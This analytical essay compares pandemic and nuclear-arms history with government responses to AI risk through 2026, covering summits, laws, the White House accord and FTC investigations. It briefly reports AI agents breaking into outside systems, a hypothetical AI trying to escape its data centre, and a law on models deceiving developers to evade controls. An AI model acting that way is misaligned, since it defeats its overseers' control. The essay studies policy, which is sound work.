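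Wealthy countries are the most relevant to predictions about AI, but the general measures are less informative for them. The United States had the highest preparedness score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries had lower age-adjusted death rates. Ledesma and colleagues point out that the United States ranked only 30th among the 57 on risk environment. A country can therefore lead the world in scientific and medical capacity and still use it poorly.

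### Reform after the emergency

Soares's more important claim is that governments did not learn from the pandemic. His test case has a longer history than his post suggests. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021), in 2014 the American government paused funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, after a controversy over influenza experiments. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a required review of risks and benefits. The government had thus shown some restraint without a disaster to prompt it, and had relaxed it before the pandemic began.

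One reader asked Soares whether he would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. They did not, but in May 2025, about two and a half years after Soares judged the effort a failure, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend similar federally funded work elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order shows that a pandemic can lead to restrictions after a delay, but it fell well short of the worldwide ban Soares had in mind. It was also politically attractive because of the dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

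Money for prevention has been hard to secure. The Biden administration's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but this was dropped during negotiations in Congress. A commenter on Soares's post blamed a lack of public pressure, which fits a wider pattern in which voters tend to give politicians little credit for prevention. Another pointed out that Congress had approved smaller sums. Internationally, the WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more a year in outside funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up at the World Bank that year, had raised about $2 billion in total by late 2023. In August 2025 the American health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on messenger RNA vaccines, the greatest success of the 2020 response.

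The main international reform is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the organisation's member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to strengthen their surveillance and health systems and to share the benefits of research more fairly. Under its most contested part, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens, and participating manufacturers would make available to the WHO about 20% of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as donations. Member states could not settle the details in 2025 and left them to an annex, which they had to adopt before any country could sign the agreement. The agreement would then take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it. The United States, which announced its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, took no part in the final negotiations.

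Britain has been better at identifying its mistakes. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry into political decisions made 19 recommendations, mainly about how the four governments should organise decision-making in an emergency. One British reader of Soares's post had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic, and thought the real problem was that so few people tried. Another commenter noted that campaigners expect major legislation to take six to ten years. By that standard, Soares judged too early, but slow reform is still a serious weakness if the next danger arrives sooner.

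### What carries over to AI

The pandemic was certainly a clear warning about pandemics, and by the autumn of 2020 the lack of good data no longer excused delay. But Soares's claim that institutions failed is too broad. Many governments failed to detect the virus early and act promptly, and most have done too little to prevent another outbreak. However, regulators, companies and public funders developed vaccines remarkably quickly, and some governments kept deaths low from the start. COVID-19 provides less evidence about the difficulty of AI than about his other two premises.

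Soares has good reasons to think that restraining AI is harder than banning gain-of-function research. Companies and investors expect enormous profits from AI, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract than the evidence of a disease that is filling hospitals. Governments that acted too late against COVID-19 in March 2020 also had further chances in the autumn, whereas people might be unable to recover from deploying a superintelligent system they cannot control.

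In other respects the pandemic was the harder problem. Slowing the virus required hundreds of millions of people to change their daily lives within days, and cases could double in less than a week. Restraining the most advanced AI would require cooperation from a far smaller number of actors, namely companies and governments, and they might have years to prepare. Public trust seems to have mattered a great deal for infections, but for AI it may matter less than trust between rival states, which these studies did not measure.

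One objection to the argument is that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. The American record in 2020 is an example, since developing a vaccine was scientifically much harder than allowing hospitals to run their own tests. A defender of Soares replied that past successes are not enough, because AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have, and advocates could not get them to do so even after a pandemic. This reply depends on AI being as difficult as Soares believes, a claim about technology that the history of COVID-19 cannot confirm.

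The pandemic gives more reason to worry about restraint in AI development than about alignment research. Governments readily paid for vaccines but were late to impose restrictions, and a similar pattern with AI would mean generous funding for technical solutions but reluctance to slow development. The comparison with vaccines may be too hopeful for alignment, however. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting how many people in a trial fall ill, but they have no equally reliable way to find out whether a very capable AI system will remain safe once people can no longer control it.

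## What the nuclear age shows

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for restraint between rivals. COVID-19 was a sudden emergency, but states created the nuclear danger themselves, and for about eighty years their leaders have had to decide how many weapons to make and whether to use them.

### Forecasts of a world full of bombs

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The weapons have spread to far fewer countries than officials once feared. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have them within a decade. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) lists the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By early 1973 only China and, in secret, Israel had built any. India exploded a device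 in 1974, South Africa made six bombs and later dismantled them, and the other four never made one.

A month after McNamara's warning, Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Perhaps the gloomiest forecast came from the British analyst Leonard Beaton, who in 1966 thought there could be 32 by 1995. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

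How much credit governments deserve for this depends on how good the forecasts were. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and described what might happen without one. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the later count doesn't show that he was wrong. Other forecasters were more clearly mistaken. Yusuf found that they focused on which countries could build a bomb and neglected which ones wanted to. Many countries had reasons not to build one, including American promises to defend them. Pelopidas (2011) argues that the metaphor of "proliferation" has biased how American experts read the nuclear record. If most countries never wanted the bomb, part of the gap between forecast and outcome reflects the forecasters' error and is little evidence of skilful policy.

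The Non-Proliferation Treaty still deserves some of the credit. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and members that have them promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. They missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency gained wider inspection powers afterwards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003.

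The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, in the middle of their own arms race. Each gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither had to give up any of its own. The two governments could therefore cooperate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while failing to limit their own arsenals. Their incentives explain this difference more easily than a general level of competence does.

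### From the Baruch Plan to 70,000 warheads

The first attempt to control the bomb internationally had failed two decades earlier. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed in the meantime, and the talks ended without agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so perhaps no terms would have worked.

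The American arsenal grew from 299 warheads in 1950 to 31,255 in 1967, by the government's count. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986.

Poor intelligence encouraged this growth. In August 1949 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one five days later. Later errors were mostly overestimates. In 1957 American intelligence predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when there were actually four. Yusuf thinks these overestimates helped arms control, but also gave the American security establishment grounds for building many more weapons than it needed to deter an attack. As Carlsmith's stag hunt implies, restraint depends on sound beliefs about risk, and exaggerating a rival's strength can damage restraint as much as complacency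 does.

By January 2026 the total had fallen to about 12,187 warheads, 83% below the peak, according to SIPRI. Most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when both sides had much less reason to compete. Testing has nearly stopped too, although the comprehensive test ban of 1996 has never taken legal effect because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. From 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

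### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let inspectors from each country visit the other's bases. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

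Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined and called for a new treaty that would include China. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

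The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue like this since 2010 without tangible results. As of December there were no negotiations on a successor treaty. In May, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. Negotiators had by then cut many contentious passages, including one on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

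Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for any of this, because American and Russian officials had counted and inspected each other's missiles for decades. SIPRI expects the number of warheads worldwide to start rising again in the coming years, so a society can apparently learn restraint and then give it up within a generation.

### Two close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down, and the heat was almost unbearable. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief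 of staff of the submarine brigade, calmed him down, and B-59 surfaced. By Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots. Witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo.

Very little of the system worked that day. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals its ships would use, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. The rules probably did not allow Savitsky to fire on his own authority, which was a real safeguard. But Arkhipov could as easily have sailed on one of the other three submarines in the group instead of B-59.

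The second case is less clear. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He told them it was a false alarm, reasoning that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

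Petrov did not control any missiles, and if he had reported an attack, senior commanders could still have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing. He was arguably one safeguard among several. But the commanders would have had only minutes, and relations with Washington were very poor. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov, an engineer, also believed that other officers on the rota, whose training was purely military, might have passed the warning on. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook up to date, which was unlikely to encourage other officers to act as he had. Petrov's case can be seen as a flawed system in which some safeguards still worked, whereas most of the protection on B-59 came from one man.

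### Reliable organisations and normal accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified American records to compare two theories of such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High-reliability theory holds that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely for a very long time if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train people thoroughly and learn from mistakes. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan says the theory's supporters believe that a well-designed organisation can make up for human weaknesses and act more rationally than any individual.

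Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it. Safety devices can increase the risk because they add more parts.

Two American incidents show how. On 25 October 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the bell that sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air. The pilots were already taxiing when an officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights to stop them. In January 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American radar base at Thule in Greenland. Bombers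 flew over the base so that, if it went silent, commanders could ask the crew whether an attack had destroyed it or a communication line had failed. If the crash had set off a nuclear explosion, the base and the bomber would have gone silent together, just as in a Soviet attack.

Thule is the same kind of common-cause failure as two hospital generators that share a fuel tank. *Limits of safety*, Sagan's short summary of his findings, lists three limits on nuclear safety: hidden failures of this sort, tight coupling, and the interests of the people involved, which hinder learning from accidents. For example, reporting a near-accident in full may damage an air base commander's career.

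Sagan concluded that the history fitted normal accident theory better, and he found many incidents in the archives that outsiders had never heard of. But no weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, despite dozens of crashes, fires and losses, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with a theory that predicts disaster. Organisations also learned a little. After Thule, the American air force stopped flying nuclear bombs on routine alert. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, nevertheless argue that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The evidence is consistent with an organisation being excellent at daily routine but poor at noticing how its own precautions could combine to cause a disaster.

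### What eight decades of survival can tell us

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch its missiles because of a false alarm. False alarms are common. Vice reports 43 to 255 a year between 1977 and 1983, most of them still secret. In much simplified form, the calculation is

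yearly chance of war ≈ false alarms per year × chance that leaders believe one × chance that they then launch

If there were 100 alarms a year, for example, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk would be about 1%. The full model treats calm and tense periods separately, because leaders are more likely to believe a warning when they already expect an attack. Its median estimate is 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how leaders would behave. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several kinds of evidence and estimated the yearly risk of any nuclear war between the two countries at 0.38%, and of nuclear war anywhere at 1.1%.

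It may seem that the long absence of nuclear war must rule out the higher figures. It rules out fewer of them than one might expect. If the risk is the same every year, then

chance of no war in n years = (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so a nuclear war between two armed states has been possible for 77 years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
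|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 39% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. Someone who first thought those two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 67%. The difference matters because a civilization at 0.1% manages its weapons fairly well, while one at 1% will probably have a nuclear war within a century. Vice quotes Seth Baum, who co-authored the model, as writing that the absence of nuclear war proves "that we have been lucky". That goes too far in the other direction, since no great luck was necessary if the risk was 0.1% a year. The real risk has also varied, and was surely far higher in October 1962 than in most other months.

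Another difficulty is that only survivors can look back. If 100 planets each had a 2% yearly risk of a nuclear war that would kill everyone, about 21 would remain after 77 years, and historians on all of them would see a record with no nuclear war. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argued that this effect, which they called the "anthropic shadow", leads people to underestimate such risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) disputes that it creates any bias. One reason to side with him is that about 93 of 100 planets with a yearly risk of 0.1% would survive, so a survivor who did not know which group their planet belonged to would still have grounds to think it was one of the safer ones. The shortness of the record is a bigger problem than this effect, which matters less for nuclear war than for total extinction because a nuclear war would probably leave some people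 alive to record it.

### How AI differs

Physical constraints did much to make nuclear restraint possible. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or considerably more highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can produce, so inspectors can track the material. Training the most advanced AI systems also takes great numbers of scarce, specialised chips, which governments could in principle track. Once a system exists, however, anyone who obtains the files can copy them quickly and run them on far less hardware than training required. Nuclear tests are also easy to detect, since a sizeable underground explosion registers on seismometers in other countries, whereas a dangerous training run would look from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

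Nuclear weapons belong to states and earn no revenue, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and sell access to them, so each month of delay costs them money. Governments therefore have to restrain an industry as well as one another. They may also have to act on weaker evidence of danger. Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research secret before the war, but nearly all nuclear diplomacy came after Hiroshima, when the weapon's effects were clear.

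Deterrence may be the hardest part of the nuclear record to apply to AI. It works because each government can expect its missiles to launch only on its orders, and expects its rival to retaliate if it launches them. Loss of control over AI would begin with a developer's own system, and a rival's threats would not restrain that system.

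## How governments have responded to AI since 2023

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, several writers predicted how governments would react to AI, and events since then allow a rough test. Pessimists expected officials to overlook the danger, or to do nothing useful even after a warning. Their critics thought governments would treat AI much as they had treated other frightening technologies.

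### What people expected

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10%. People look to one another to learn whether alarm is appropriate, and a fire alarm removes the doubt. Yudkowsky thought nothing would do this for AGI. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, understood him to mean that no development would make open alarm about AGI socially acceptable instead of embarrassing.

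In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett collected other examples of what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pictured a small team building AGI in a basement, which would leave governments almost nothing to react to. In a 2022 scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, one AI model tries to escape its data centre and another helps someone make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, but the public forgets each incident within days, as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that people would react more strongly, because they understand oil spills but would see these incidents as signs of worse to come from a new technology.

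Soares's October 2022 post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, drew similar disagreement. One reader reported that a prediction market gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led safety work at the US government's AI safety institute, took a middle position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of handling a new problem with very high stakes, but COVID-19 made him less confident. He still gave ordinary political influence a much better chance of working than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

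*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, when societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it. These examples show that societies can resist commercial incentives, but not that they hold back the right technologies, since the vaccine ban may well have led to deaths.

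These forecasts concern whether governments would pay attention and, separately, whether they would do anything that made developers safer. A fair test of any response has to consider how soon it came, whether anyone could enforce it, how well officials understood the danger, and how it changed what developers did.

### Summits and safety institutes

In November 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, through problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. No AI system had yet caused a disaster, so governments were responding to a forecast. Pessimists had thought they would fail to do this, although the declaration imposed no obligations on anyone.

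At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Most of them later published a framework, so the summit had some effect, though each company still judged its own compliance.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, usually by agreement with the developer, and neither can demand access. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one working day. The testing changed what OpenAI did, but this was easy to achieve because OpenAI had its own reasons to want a secure product. Persuading a company to hold back a profitable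 model would be a harder test of an institute's influence.

Political interest in safety soon weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Both countries also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, though the institutes continued to test models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

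### From Biden's order to the White House accord

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. Unlike the declaration, the order had legal force, but it only required companies to disclose information. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent reporting rule that might have outlived it.

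Trump later moved some way back towards oversight. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine the most advanced models before their public release, apparently because of concern about cybersecurity. During the summer, developers disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have:

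- internal controls that watch models for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of its board to review the audits and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The name can mislead because, on the same day, Trump told federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence. In recent American statements, the term therefore covers AI in general, including systems far below human ability at most tasks.

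The accord is a sensible response to the summer's incidents because it asks companies to prevent models from accessing systems they should not enter. Its weakness is enforcement. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that nobody can formally enforce the accord, that Trump called it "morally binding", and that some commentators doubt how strict and clear the promised controls are. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

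Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have set minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held the first board review. Deadlines four months after the signing are fairly prompt and make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, though the companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

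### Investigations after the summer of 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has powers that the accord lacks. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of its investigation. The agency confirmed on 30 September that it was examining the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on incidents, safeguards and marketing. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes these demands as subpoenas. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

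Hobbhahn's story matches events poorly here. The incidents were milder than the ones he imagined, yet the agency confirmed an investigation less than three months after the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Reuters called the investigation the first official American enforcement action over AI agents that had escaped control. A federal task force that Trump set up in October has also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some reports.

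It is less clear whether the FTC is investigating the right problem. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that reviews of the agents' logs showed them following instructions and not acting on their own. But alignment researchers worry about agents that carry out instructions by means nobody intended, and Ferguson's distinction does not rule that out. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors. That is a real risk, since large firms can afford paperwork that would put a small one out of business, but it also gives officials a reason to distrust developers who ask for regulation.

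By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company. Anthropic, which applied to go public on the day of the demand for testimony, told investors that the investigation might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If it does, a consumer-protection agency could affect AI development more than the summits did, even without a law written for AI.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

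The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Of the measures considered here, the Act gives the clearest account of the danger and carries the strongest penalties, but regulators have had these powers for only a few months.

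The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. They were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission pointed to missing technical standards, but companies had also lobbied for relief and European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China. The delay shows that competitive pressure can weaken a law after its adoption. It is weaker evidence about the danger of losing control of AI, because the rules for the most capable models went ahead on schedule.

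In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less strict law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Few laws anywhere had addressed such a specific concern of alignment researchers. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and most of the duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

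New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after securing amendments that removed the ban and cut the highest fine to $3 million. From January 2027, the law will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has acted on more familiar dangers. A 2025 law forbids using AI to provide psychotherapy, and since January 2026 another has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

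The federal government has been divided over attempts to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Talks between the United States and China

Restraint between states depends above all on the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping, at a White House meeting in September 2026, agreed on a dialogue about AI, to meet by November. In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

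Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Shared tests would be useful because each side needs to believe that the other also sees the danger, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

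After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi wanted people always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This position goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is one official's account of a conversation, and it includes no definition of a major military action and no means of verification.

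At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and noted that Washington had tightened export controls on advanced chips only days earlier. Those controls may slow Chinese AI, but they also make it harder for China to believe that the United States wants mutual restraint rather than an advantage.

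### Whether attention has become constraint

| Response | Speed | Understanding of the danger | Binding force | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Seoul and the institutes | fast | good | none | published frameworks, some security fixes |
| Biden's order | fast | good | reporting only, until revoked | small |
| EU AI Act | slow to reach enforcement | good for general-purpose models | strong | too early to judge enforcement |
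| California and New York laws | moderate | good | reporting, with low fines | more disclosure |
| White House accord | fast after the incidents | good on hacking and weapons | none | due from December 2026 |
| FTC investigation | fast after the incidents | partial | strong power to obtain evidence | not yet visible |
| US–China talks | agreed after the incidents | partial | none | none visible |

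The ratings are rough, but they show that governments acted quickly mainly where they asked little of developers. Most of the binding measures mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model. The pauses that developers announced in 2026 were voluntary.

Barnett emphasised that by late 2023, AI had already drawn a presidential order, a summit, a hearing in Congress and a statement on extinction signed by leading scientists, though it had done little harm and had small economic effects. The timing suggested to him that impressive language models had prompted most of this attention, rather than campaigning by people worried about AI. He expected rules to tighten as systems became more capable, and gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting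 deception in the most powerful models.

Three years are too few to refute that forecast. Suppose Barnett's probability was 75%, and that in every year without such rules they had the same chance of arriving. That chance would be about 12% a year over eleven years. With eight years left, the probability of getting the rules in time would be

1 − 0.88⁸ ≈ 0.64

or 64%, even if no law so far meets his conditions. California's duty to report deception goes part of the way, although it does not require developers to run tests that would reveal it.

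He also feared that governments would regulate hastily and badly. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned bypassing copy protection, even for people who infringed no copyright, and may have discouraged cryptography research. So far, American politicians have more often weakened AI rules before passing them than rushed strict ones through.

MIRI gives the same early attention much less weight. Its list includes a Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and a State Department-commissioned report that described loss of control as a possible extinction-level threat. No binding federal safety law followed either one. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that governments had produced nothing close to a serious response by August 2025.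 An unnamed policy adviser quoted there said most members of Congress did not believe AI companies' claims that they were working on superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's forecast that there would be no fire alarm for AGI was half right. Heads of government now discuss catastrophic AI in public without embarrassment, which he did not expect to happen in time. But there is still no shared belief that AGI is imminent, and governments have not acted together to avert the danger.

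Competition explains much of the gap between how much attention governments have paid to AI and how much they have constrained it. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and European leaders had similar worries when they delayed their rules. However, weak rules do not prove incompetence. An official who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000 may reasonably prefer requiring disclosure to halting development, and would be failing only if better evidence should have changed that estimate. MIRI judges the same laws more harshly because it expects extinction if development continues.

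### Critics who think governments worried about the wrong risks

Some scholars believe extreme risks have had too much attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of the companies and infrastructure AI depends on. They point out that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the scientists' warning about extinction in a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament, and that SB 1047 aimed to prevent harm from models that did not yet exist. They also cite other critics who argue that such concerns divert effort from present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups.

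Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules gives this argument some support, because job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection while the rules on general-purpose models are already in force. The evidence of diversion is weaker elsewhere. SB 1047 failed, and governments have also acted against everyday harms. Illinois restricted AI in therapy and hiring, the FTC's case concerns harm to consumers, and on 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

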